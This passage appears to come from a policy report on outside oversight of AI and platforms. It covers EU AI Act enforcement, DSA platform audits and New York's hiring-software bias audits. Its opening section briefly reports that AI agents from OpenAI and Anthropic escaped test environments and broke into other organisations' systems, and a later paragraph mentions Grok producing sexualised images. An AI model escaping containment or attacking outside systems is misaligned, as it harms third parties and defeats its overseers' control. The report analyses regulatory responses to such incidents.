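The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of the most capable models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests went to more than 30 providers, according to a Chinese legal analysis, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026).

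In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the agents that had broken into other organisations' systems that year. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not name the companies but said the AI Office's requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. One security question was whether companies test models in environments the models can't break out of.

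On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission had also asked whether the agents had hit any organisations based in the EU. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

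Opening proceedings would not mean that either company had broken the law. The Commission would have to set out preliminary findings and give the company at least 21 days to answer them before imposing a fine. The Commission can demand documents or evaluate a model without opening proceedings, so a delay until January would not stop the investigation.

### The dispute over research

The companies' best defence may be that the Act did not apply. The Act exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the model goes on the market (text in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The incidents happened during tests, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Huxiu calls this a structural gap, because the Act's duties depend on a provider placing a model on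 the market.

The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. An agent that escapes from a laboratory test does not fit that definition well, even if it attacks real companies, as these agents did.

Stanciuc reports another theory, from people familiar with the Commission's plans, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission's guidelines give this theory some support because they treat everything a provider develops from one large training run as a single model. If OpenAI's research model came from the same run as a model it sells in Europe, the company's duties might cover both. Nobody outside OpenAI has established whether the two models share a training run.

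The Commission's case is easier to make for the few agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. If that model was already on the European market in July, testing it was not pre-release testing. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident, but that this duty may not cover future incidents. A company could have the same accident next year with only unreleased models and not have to report it to the AI Office.

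Other European laws still apply to exempt research, so the exemption does not make a break-in lawful. The exemption matters for outside assessment because the most serious known failures happened inside the companies. If the companies' reading of it prevails, the AI Office's power to send in experts will not cover unreleased models, even though the danger may begin before release, and assessors will see those models only by invitation.

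### Why most high-risk providers assess themselves

When the high-risk rules begin, a provider of hiring software will have to manage the software's risks, check its training data for bias, document its design, and make sure that it is accurate enough and that people can oversee it. Before selling the software, the provider must show that it meets these requirements, in a process called conformity assessment. For almost every high-risk use, including hiring, credit and benefits, the provider does this alone by reviewing its own documents and procedures. It then signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on its product.

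Lawmakers chose self-assessment partly because Europe's certification firms had experience with physical products but little with software used to evaluate people. They intended it as a starting point. It spares small companies the cost of an outside audit, but no outsider checks for risks the provider has missed.

Outside certifiers, which the Act calls notified bodies, have a role in two areas: regulated products whose own safety laws already require outside certification, and biometrics, such as identifying people by their faces. A biometrics provider may assess itself if it fully applies official European standards, and otherwise needs a notified body. Finishing the delayed standards could therefore reduce the number of outside checks. For police and immigration systems that need this check, a public authority acts as the notified body.

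The notified body examines the provider's quality management and technical documentation. It can inspect the training and test data, and run its own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory. As a last resort, it can examine the trained model, including its weights. This is better access than most evaluators of frontier models get. A certificate for a biometric system lasts up to four years, during which the body periodically audits the provider's procedures. However, the provider chooses and pays the body, so the usual conflict of interest remains.

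*Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, examines how well organisations assess risks to people's rights. The agency interviewed providers, deployers and experts about AI in asylum, education, employment, policing and public benefits. Many thought about data protection, and some about discrimination, but they rarely considered other rights systematically and often did not know how to. They also relied heavily on human oversight, which fails if the person overseeing the software accepts its recommendations without question.

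These interviews took place before the high-risk rules applied and were not a representative sample, so they can't show how common the problem is, but they do show the starting point for self-assessment. The agency also warned about a provision that lets providers decide that a system on the high-risk list is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. A provider that uses this exception too freely avoids even the self-assessment.

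A company can't tell whether its software disadvantages an ethnic group without knowing who belongs to it, but European law tightly restricts the use of data on ethnicity. The Act previously allowed only providers of high-risk systems to use such data to find and correct bias. The 2026 amendment also allows deployers and providers of other systems to do so when strictly necessary.

### What the Act gives affected people

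Some deployers will have to carry out a fundamental-rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. They must describe whom the system will affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee it and what happens if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, banks that score credit, and life and health insurers.

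Under the Act, a city council that uses hiring software must assess the risk to applicants' rights, but an ordinary private employer, such as a supermarket chain, need not do so for the same software. No independent party has to check the assessment. Organisations that do the assessment send the results to the national authority that supervises AI products, and most public bodies also put a summary in an EU database.

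Equality bodies and data-protection authorities have stronger powers. They can obtain the documents that the Act requires companies to keep on a high-risk system if they need them for their work. If the documents don't show whether the system has violated someone's rights, these bodies can ask the supervising authority to organise a technical test, in which they take part. This is the closest the Act comes to an audit on behalf of affected people. An applicant can't order such a test, but she can take her suspicion to an equality body, which can request one without the provider's invitation. However, the Act does not require many of these documents until December 2027.

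The results will depend on the national authorities. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* notes that each country still has to give its authorities enough resources. The authorities can call on the scientific panel, which may help an equality body that employs lawyers but no engineers.

Anyone who believes someone has broken the Act can complain to the supervising authority. The authority must consider the complaint but does not have to give the complainant a decision. The AI Office accepts complaints about the systems it supervises and requires complainants to identify themselves. Only people with a professional connection to the provider can report anonymously, through a separate whistleblower tool (PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*).

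Companies that build products on general-purpose models can complain about those models through a dedicated channel (European Commission's *Complaints channel downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*). If a complaint leads to proceedings, the company that made it can comment before the Commission closes the case. The implementing regulation gives no such right to a person whose data an escaped agent has exposed.

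Finally, the applicant will have a right to an explanation if a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects her in a way she believes has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The employer must tell her what part the system played and the main reasons for the decision. She will not get the provider's test results, and an employer that bought the software may not understand the software's ranking well enough to explain it.

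European data-protection law already gives a similar right when a decision is fully automated. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an Austrian customer who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check was entitled to an understandable account of how the system had used her data. A formula alone would not be enough. If a company says the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person can see.

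## Compulsory audits of large online platforms in the EU

The AI Act often lets a provider comply without an outside assessor, but the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires independent audits of the largest online platforms. Every year, these platforms must assess the risks their services pose to society, and an independent auditor must check whether they did this properly. Platforms have published two full rounds of these audits and part of a third.

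### From the risk assessment to a fine

The strictest rules cover platforms and search engines that at least 45 million people in the EU, about a tenth of the population, use each month. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, explains that the European Commission designates these services and enforces the rules against them. They include TikTok, X, Google Search, the Chinese marketplace AliExpress and the German clothing shop Zalando. Each year follows the same sequence:

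1. The platform assesses its "systemic risks". These include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children. It must also do this before launching a feature that is likely to have a critical impact on those risks.
2. It takes reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks.
3. An auditor whom the platform hires and pays judges whether it has met these and its other duties under the Act.
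4. Unless the opinion is fully positive, the platform has a month to say how it will follow the auditor's recommendations. If it rejects one, it must give its reasons and describe any alternative measures.
5. The platform publishes the risk assessment, the audit and its reply within three months of receiving the audit. It may remove confidential information, but the authorities get the full versions.
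6. The Commission uses the reports alongside its own evidence. It can investigate a platform and fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

An audit's result does not by itself determine whether the platform is penalised. *EU's Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise* (Scott, 2026) reports that the Commission had fined X, AliExpress and the marketplace Temu a total of €870 million by early December 2026.

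These risk assessments cover much more than Anthropic's risk reports, because a platform has to consider discrimination, privacy and children's wellbeing. It also has to consider people who never use it, such as a woman shown in a fake sexual image that users share.

### What the rules ask of auditors

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (European Commission, 2023) sets out the detailed rules. In the previous 12 months, an auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the subject of the audit. This rules out a firm that advised on the platform's internal controls or ran a one-off test of its moderation system, but not a firm that audits its accounts. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, adds that an auditor can't serve the same platform for more than ten years in a row or take a fee that depends on the result. The platform still chooses and pays the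 auditor, and experiments in other industries have linked this arrangement to lenient audits.

Auditors have a legal right to access all the data they need, including personal data, and the platform's computer systems, test environments, staff and premises. The platform must attach its contract with the auditor to the audit report.

The auditor must reach "reasonable assurance", meaning high but not absolute confidence. It first estimates how likely the platform is to break each rule, how likely the platform's controls are to miss a problem, and how likely the audit is to miss it too. The greater these risks, the more evidence the auditor needs.

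An auditor may work from samples but must justify their size and consider groups such as children and minorities. For example, a platform might make 2% of its moderation decisions in a minority language and get 30% of those wrong. A random sample of 300 decisions across the platform would include about six in that language, and there is a 16% chance (0.994<sup>300</sup>) that it would contain none of the mistakes. Even if the auditor found two, that would suggest an error rate below 1%. A separate sample of 300 decisions in that language would contain about 90 mistakes.

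The rules emphasise algorithms, including recommender systems, which choose what each user sees. The auditor must analyse how the algorithms work, for example from design documents and logs, and must test them if it has reasonable doubts about the platform's account. Tests could include reproducing the platform's accuracy figures, running the system in a simulated environment, collecting data from the live service or trying to make the system fail. An auditor without such doubts must still test the platform's internal controls but may never have to test the algorithms.

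For each duty, the auditor reaches one of three conclusions:

- **Positive:** the platform complied.
- **Positive with comments:** the platform complied, but the auditor suggests improvements or questions the benchmarks the platform set for itself.
- **Negative:** the platform did not comply.

One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. If the auditor can't reach a conclusion, it has to explain why.

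### The audit that X rejected

FTI Consulting, a business advisory firm, audited X for the year to 23 August 2024. It did the work between 17 March and 26 August 2024 (FTI Consulting, 2024). The Commission was already investigating how X managed its systemic risks.

The Act requires a platform to assess how its recommender systems, moderation, advertising and use of data affect each systemic risk, including risks to fundamental rights. FTI applied this requirement to a policy that X calls "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach", under which X leaves more borderline posts up but limits how far they spread. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, explains that X treated the policy only as a way of reducing risk. FTI expected X also to consider whether it increased risk. The policy protects authors' freedom of expression, but a post that stays up can still harm the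 person it attacks.

FTI examined X's records for evidence that it had assessed each of these influences, and found basic gaps. X said it had separately assessed the risks from its use of data, but could not produce that assessment. FTI wrote that it had not seen evidence of "robust and effective" risk assessments. In another part of the audit, FTI ran readability tests on X's terms and conditions to check whether they were in plain language.

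FTI gave negative conclusions on X's analysis of what influenced its risks and on its measures to reduce them. It reached no conclusion on whether X had kept the supporting documents, because it could not verify that they existed. No other auditor in the first round gave a negative conclusion on risk assessment or mitigation.

X's formal reply, published as its *Audit Implementation Report* (2024), is dated 27 September. According to Albert, X refused to follow the recommendations on systemic risk. It argued that the law was still unclear and that the Commission might eventually disagree with FTI. This could have been a reason to postpone an expensive change, but it hardly explains why X could not assess its own policy in writing.

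X then replaced FTI with the accounting firm BDO. BDO's *Independent Service Auditor’s Report* (2025) covers the period from 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025. BDO reached no conclusion on the duties that the Commission was investigating, so the second audit could not show whether X had fixed the problems FTI had found. Albert points out that X could have predicted this, because BDO belongs to an industry group that recommends reaching no conclusion on duties under investigation. But the Act allows a platform to change auditors, and X may have had other reasons for doing so.

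FTI's audit was less strict about data access, concluding that X was giving outside researchers the access to public data that the Act requires. Six weeks earlier, in *Commission sends preliminary findings to X* (2024), the European Commission had taken the opposite preliminary view. In the decision behind its €120 million fine of December 2025, the European Commission (2026) confirmed that X had broken this duty. FTI had relied on a review of X's internal processes, which can't show what happens to researchers who apply for data. Asking some of the applicants might have shown this.

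### How the opinions were distributed

Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the 19 audits in the first round. FTI audited X, and Holistic AI, a company that specialises in assessing AI, audited Wikipedia. Zornetta doubts that accounting firms have all the expertise needed to judge moderation and algorithms, and notes that many already had business relationships with the platforms they audited.

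Every first-round report except Wikipedia's contained at least one negative conclusion, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. The fullest count of the second round is KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), though KPMG is one of the auditors. Of 23 services, 19 received a negative overall opinion. The adult site Stripchat received a positive opinion, Snapchat received a positive opinion with comments, and Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion.

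The overall opinions make compliance look worse than the individual conclusions do, only 6% of which were negative. Google (2024) listed about 65 duties that applied to YouTube. If each had an independent 6% chance of a negative conclusion, the overall opinion would be negative 98% of the time (1 − 0.94<sup>65</sup>). A platform that is slow to answer complaints can therefore get the same overall opinion as one that ignores a serious danger to children.

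The conclusions on systemic risk are more informative. KPMG gives these figures for the second round:

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify and assess the risks | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Consider how algorithms, moderation and other factors affect them | 41% | 36% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce the risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

Across all duties, the share of negative conclusions fell from 11% to 6% between the two rounds. KPMG calls this a steady improvement, but the percentages leave out duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion. Some of the apparent progress may therefore come from duties that went from a negative conclusion to no conclusion. For example, FTI reached negative conclusions on X's risk management in the first round, and BDO reached no conclusion on the same duties in the second.

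Wikipedia went from no negative conclusions to the highest share of any service, with the same auditor. This is partly because the auditor gave one conclusion for each article of the law, and KPMG counted that conclusion once for every duty in the article.

Zornetta reports that in the first round of audits, auditors found material inaccuracies in the transparency reports of nearly every platform. In the second round, 43% of the conclusions were negative on the duty to promptly tell people who report content, such as a fake sexual image of themselves, what happened to it and how they can challenge the decision.

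Zornetta and KPMG worked from the public versions of the audit reports, so they could not measure how much the platforms redacted. The duties that auditors skipped are a bigger problem, because even the Commission's full copies of the reports contain no conclusions about them.

### Procedure and substance

The Commission's rules require auditors to judge whether a platform identified its risks appropriately and whether its measures against them work. But most auditors in the first round checked whether the platform had a documented process. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) gives the example of EY's audit of YouTube. EY inspected the criteria YouTube used to score the probability and severity of each risk, but apparently did not question those criteria or assess the risks itself.

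The auditors say nobody had told them what compliance meant. Their industry body, the European Contact Group, complained about the lack of benchmarks and methods while the Commission was drafting the rules in 2023. Zornetta largely agrees. The law requires auditors to reach a high level of confidence about vague duties, which she calls effectively impossible without shared standards.

Holznagel replies that the Act itself is the standard and that auditors have to interpret it, even if they sometimes disagree with one another. EY's contract with Meta excluded legal interpretation and left Meta to define ambiguous terms. For example, Meta defined "timely" handling of a complaint as handling it within 72 hours. An auditor that accepts such a definition checks the company only against the company's own standard, as an auditor could under the White House accord.

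The Commission's rules encourage this. Under them, auditors should base their criteria on the platform's benchmarks, and if a platform meets a benchmark that the auditor wants to criticise, the conclusion should be "positive with comments". Holznagel is right that auditors could have been bolder, but an auditor that passed a platform with a weak benchmark could cite the rules to defend its decision.

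Auditors were especially cautious about algorithms. EY stated that it gave no assurance on the design, operation or monitoring of YouTube's algorithmic systems, and KPMG and Deloitte made similar statements in other audits. The Act requires large platforms to offer recommendations that don't use a profile of the user. Campaigners had complained that Facebook and Instagram did not save users' choice of these recommendations, so users had to keep selecting them. EY did not mention the problem, although using the apps for a while should have been enough to find it.

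The Contact Group also advises auditors, in many cases, not to give a conclusion on a duty that the Commission is investigating, because the Commission may have evidence they haven't seen. EY reached no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's duties for this reason. Albert suspects that the audit firms are also worried about liability if the Commission later contradicts them. Holznagel finds no basis in the Act for these gaps, and notes that EY said Facebook had cooperated fully.

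As a result, the public gets no independent opinion where there is most reason for concern. KPMG reached no conclusion on AliExpress's systemic risks in 2024, and the Commission later fined AliExpress €550 million over illegal, unsafe and counterfeit products.

Auditors can judge substance when they are willing to. In the third round, Pornhub again refused to check the age of every visitor, arguing that this would endanger adults' privacy and push people towards less safe sites. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes how FTI rejected the argument and found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting children for the second year running. The Commission published guidelines on protecting children in July 2025, and most companies now measure themselves against them. For this risk at least, the guidelines give auditors the kind of outside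 benchmark that the Contact Group had asked for.

The Commission has not yet decided whether auditors may stay silent during an investigation. On 4 December 2026 it opened a six-week consultation for a review of the Act. The review includes the role of outside groups in enforcing the Act.

### ChatGPT and AI features

An AI assistant built into a designated platform is part of the service, so the platform has to consider the assistant's risks. Under the Commission's rules, which mention chat functions based on large language models, auditors must begin with the platform's own controls over these functions.

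Scott and Jahangir found that generative AI now appears throughout the platforms' risk assessments. Google added the risks that people would turn to AI when thinking about suicide or form unhealthy relationships with chatbots. The Commission is investigating X over sexual images made by its chatbot, Grok. In its assessment, X acknowledged that AI makes such images cheaper to produce, but mostly described them as content made elsewhere. An auditor who checked only that X had listed the risk would miss this.

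On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot designated under the Digital Services Act (Stanciuc (2026), in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). OpenAI had declared 159.1 million users of its search function in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that these are only some of ChatGPT's users. The new duties clearly apply to search, but it is less clear how far they apply to the rest of the product. For example, whether a conversation about a medical symptom falls within the audit could depend on whether ChatGPT searched the web, which the user may not know.

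*ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI has until the end of December 2026 to comply with the rules. The first audit will cover a period that starts then, and the auditor will have up to a year to finish. Publication can take another three months, so the public may not see the report until early 2028. OpenAI will probably have replaced the models behind ChatGPT several times by then.

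The independence rules may also limit OpenAI's choice of auditor. Apollo Research and Transluce know its models well, but their current work with OpenAI might disqualify them if it counts as a related service. A firm that audits OpenAI's accounts would not have this problem, even if it knew much less about AI.

### Researchers' right to data

The Act also gives researchers a right to study the platforms without being hired by them. Researchers who meet certain conditions, including some at nonprofits, can ask for data that is already public on a platform, such as posts and the number of people who viewed them. For data that isn't public, a national regulator has to approve the researcher and the project. The detailed rules for access to non-public data took effect on 29 October 2025. The platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would endanger security or trade secrets.

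Approved researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and publish their results free of charge. They choose their own questions, but the research must concern systemic risks or the measures against them. For example, an auditor might confirm that a platform has a procedure for detecting discrimination in its advertising, while a researcher could request data on who saw which job adverts and find that women rarely saw the ones for engineers, which the women would have had no way of knowing.

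Auditors may use this research as evidence, and it could raise reasonable doubts that would oblige them to test an algorithm. There is little sign of this so far. KPMG reports that platforms received no requests for non-public data during the second round's audit period, but most of that period fell before the new rules took effect. Auditors reached no conclusion on access to public data at 24% of the services, because of the Commission's investigations.

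Access to public data will be less useful for studying ChatGPT because most conversations are private. Researchers can prompt the chatbot themselves, but they need OpenAI's records to learn how often real users receive harmful answers. To get those records, they will have to persuade a regulator that their study can protect users' privacy.

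## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

When hiring software ranks an applicant low, she can't easily find out how it treats other people like her. New York City's council passed Local Law 144 in 2021 to try to give applicants that information. Since July 2023, employers in the city that use certain hiring software have had to get an independent bias audit of it every year and publish the results. The law was the first anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

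### Which tools and employers the law covers

New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) applies to software that scores, classifies or recommends candidates and so "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. The Rules of the City of New York define this narrowly, to cover only cases where the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The law therefore doesn't cover an employer that chooses whom to interview by giving the software's score 40% of the weight and a recruiter's opinion 60%, even if a competitor must have the same software audited.

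The law covers only jobs based at an office in the city, at least part of the time, and remote jobs attached to one. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, explains in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that the duties fall on employers and employment agencies, not on the vendor that made the software.

Before using the software, a covered employer must have an audit less than a year old and publish a summary of it online. It must also give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice and tell them which qualifications and characteristics the software will assess. It can do both in a general statement on its careers page. Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but the employer can refuse unless another law, such as one protecting disabled people, entitles them to one.

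The auditor can't work for the employer or the vendor, have a significant financial interest in either, or have helped develop or use the software. The city does not approve auditors or keep a list of them. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, so a full year could cost about $547,500.

### Calculating the impact ratio

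The auditor's main task is to calculate an impact ratio for each group of candidates. This ratio is the group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If the software selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. Auditors calculate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the software, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

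With only 100 people in each group, the figure of 0.75 is very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.51 to 1.10, so the software might select women anywhere from half as often as men to slightly more often than men. If men and women had the same chance of selection, a gap at least this large would still appear about one time in six. Even with 1,000 people in each group and the same selection rates, the interval would run from 0.66 to 0.85, so the true ratio could still be above or below 0.8.

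The city does not require auditors to publish such intervals. In one example in its rules, three of the four people in a group scored above the median, giving the group a ratio of 1.00. If only two had, the ratio would have been 0.67. Auditors may leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids some meaningless figures, but small groups, often Indigenous people, may get no figure at all.

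### What the ratio can't show

An impact ratio does not show whether the software picks people who can do the job. Software that chose candidates at random would tend to get ratios close to 1.00 in large samples. The law doesn't require auditors to examine age or disability, so software that rejected everyone over 50 could still get ratios close to 1.00. The ratio also doesn't reveal mistakes about individuals. If the software misreads a qualified woman's application and wrongly selects another woman instead, the women's selection rate stays the same.

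When software scores candidates, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median for all candidates. This creates another problem, because an employer may interview only the highest scorers. If half the men and half the women score above the median, the ratio is 1.00, even if 16 of the 20 highest scorers are men.

The city also lets auditors combine data from several employers and from different kinds of jobs, which can hide discrimination in each job. In this invented example, the software favours men for one job and women for the other:

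| Job | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.40 |
| Receptionist | 20 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.40 |
| Both jobs combined | 70 of 200 | 70 of 200 | 1.00 |

A Stanford study found that hiring tools can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role, according to Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*.

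### A search of 391 employers

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues asked 155 students to look for audits and notices as a job applicant would. In autumn 2023 the students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and job listings. Across 391 employers, the study found 18 audits and 13 notices. Of these employers, 267 had openings in New York at the time, and those had published only 14 audits and 12 notices.

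These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. An employer might not use such software, might have decided that its software falls outside the narrow definition, or might send its notices by email. It might also be unlawfully withholding an audit. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is true, and the law gives applicants no formal way to challenge an employer's decision that it isn't covered. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

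The researchers also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such software elsewhere but had decided not to use it for jobs in New York, which may be the law's clearest effect on any employer in the study.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. Employers with bad results had a reason not to publish them, so this may not mean that the software was mostly fair. Auditors told researchers that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market fell below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for audits and then kept them private.

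*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) analysed a larger collection of 116 audits published by November 2024 and reported a less favourable result, with 53% containing at least one ratio below 0.8. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because an audit can report more than twenty ratios and needs only one below 0.8 to count towards the 53%. With so many small groups, some low ratios will also occur by chance.

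### Getting the data

*Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024) found that auditors often had trouble getting the data for these calculations. It drew on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners in the second half of 2023. The law makes the employer responsible for the audit, but the vendor often holds the data and has no duty to share it. Some vendors worried about exposing proprietary systems or sensitive information, and confidentiality agreements between vendors and employers also made the data harder to get. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor.

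Some employers had not recorded candidates' sex or ethnicity and argued that their software therefore could not be biased. One had no data on sex and assumed that half its candidates were women. Auditors also said that people in the field guessed candidates' race or sex from their names, although the city prohibits this.

Even an auditor with plenty of data has a lot of freedom to choose which data to use. An employer can limit an audit to certain regions or periods if the summary explains why. One interviewee said a dishonest auditor could easily pick records that "would give stellar results", though none of the interviewees admitted to doing this.

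Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some candidates, and several audits had more candidates with missing information than without. In the example of 100 men and 100 women, if there were 50 more candidates of unknown sex and all of them were women, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 20% to 53%, depending on how many of the 50 the software had selected. When the researchers made this extreme assumption for each group in turn, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed that the candidates with missing information were distributed like the others, the figure was 28%.

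When an employer has too little real data, the auditor may use test data, and the city sets no standards for it. About 16% of the audit reports relied on test data. In at least one case, the auditor used a random-number generator to produce the candidates' scores, so the results may have had nothing to do with the software.

### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. City officials had found one violation in 32 companies' published audits. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

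The 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how employers had posted the results (Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). The city might have decided after an investigation that some were not violations. But it had not used its own workbook for these reviews or consulted its technology office, so its figure of one is less reliable. Both figures come from companies that had published an audit, and don't measure compliance among those that had published none.

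The city mostly waited for complaints and received very few, likely in part because its 311 helpline misdirected callers. When the Comptroller's staff called to complain about hiring software, the helpline sent 75% of their calls to the wrong place, and one operator told a caller to complain to the employer.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to use interviews and demonstrations of the software. It would not study why so few people complained, set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or fully investigate the 17 cases the Comptroller had identified. Timko and Schmidt expect stricter enforcement, though their firm, DCI Consulting, sells these audits and would benefit from it.

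The department has since become more ambitious. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and the mayor has given him more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decisions among the department's priorities and advises companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine emphasised enforcing existing laws in a speech before an October council hearing on AI. Before he took over, the department had refused to look for violations on its own initiative. Unless he reverses that decision, employers that publish nothing will still face little risk.

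### What a rejected candidate gained

A candidate who found the notice could use it to decide whether to apply or ask for another process. But she would often have no human alternative, and the students' searches suggest that few candidates would find a notice without considerable effort.

A candidate can learn from the published figure how the software treated groups of people, possibly at other companies and for other jobs, but not what score she got or why. Wright and colleagues found that none of the audit reports explained enough for a candidate to make an informed decision.

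If a job candidate complains to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the department can seek a fine for a missing audit or notice, but it can't decide whether the employer discriminated against them. It refers discrimination claims to the city's Commission on Human Rights. The law also preserves the candidate's existing right to sue.

An audit could be most useful to her in such a lawsuit. American law recognises "disparate impact", in which a practice disadvantages a protected group without good justification, even unintentionally. A published ratio below 0.8 could help her show that the software had a disparate impact. But the employer might point out that the figure came from pooled data or a small sample, and she would still have to connect the software to her own case. An employer with a ratio above 0.8 could use the audit in its defence.

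This use of the audits also discourages employers from publishing them. A lawyer may reasonably advise a client that a fine, which the city seldom imposes, is a smaller risk than giving evidence to people who might sue. Legislators could protect employers from lawsuits based on their audits, but that would make the audits much less useful to candidates. Stricter enforcement would address the problem while keeping the audits useful to them.

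Federal support for such claims has also weakened. According to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, a federal memo in June 2026 argued that enforcing disparate-impact rules conflicts with the main federal law on employment discrimination. Private lawsuits are meanwhile testing other legal approaches. *Mobley v. Workday* concerns whether a vendor can be liable for discrimination, and *Kistler v. Eightfold AI* concerns whether a candidate's score is a consumer report, like a credit report. People can generally see and dispute their consumer reports, so a win for the candidates in *Kistler* could give them information about their own cases that no bias audit contains.

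### The case for a flawed first law

One auditor whom Groves and colleagues interviewed compared the law to a first pancake, which is always bad but has to come before the better ones. The comparison seems partly right, because the law created paying clients for a new kind of audit. Gerchick and colleagues identified 11 auditors working under it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software their firm built to automate the required tests. Some auditors also said the law had prompted clients to document their AI systems and include more staff in discussions of how to use them.

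The law also gave auditors a common calculation and made them publish the numbers, so outsiders could find the missing data and compare more than a hundred audits. Outsiders could not do the same with AI companies' risk reports, because the companies choose their own measures and redact some of the evidence.

But a market for audits does not necessarily serve candidates. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that they could earn more by helping companies prepare for audits and comply with other laws, and one said it was not their job to meet candidates' needs as well as their clients'. Later legislators have not always copied the audit requirement. The EU will let most providers of hiring software assess themselves. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) explains that Connecticut's new law, which draws on New York's, will require employers to notify candidates from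 October 2027 but not to commission audits. Connecticut courts may still consider whether an employer tested its software for bias when they judge a discrimination claim, so employers will have some reason to test it.

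## Measuring Grok's sexualised images from outside

A hiring audit depends on records that a vendor or employer holds. But when an AI system causes harm in public, outsiders can sometimes measure it without the provider's help. They did so in January 2026, after Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began editing photographs on X, xAI's social network, to undress the people in them.

### Undressing on request

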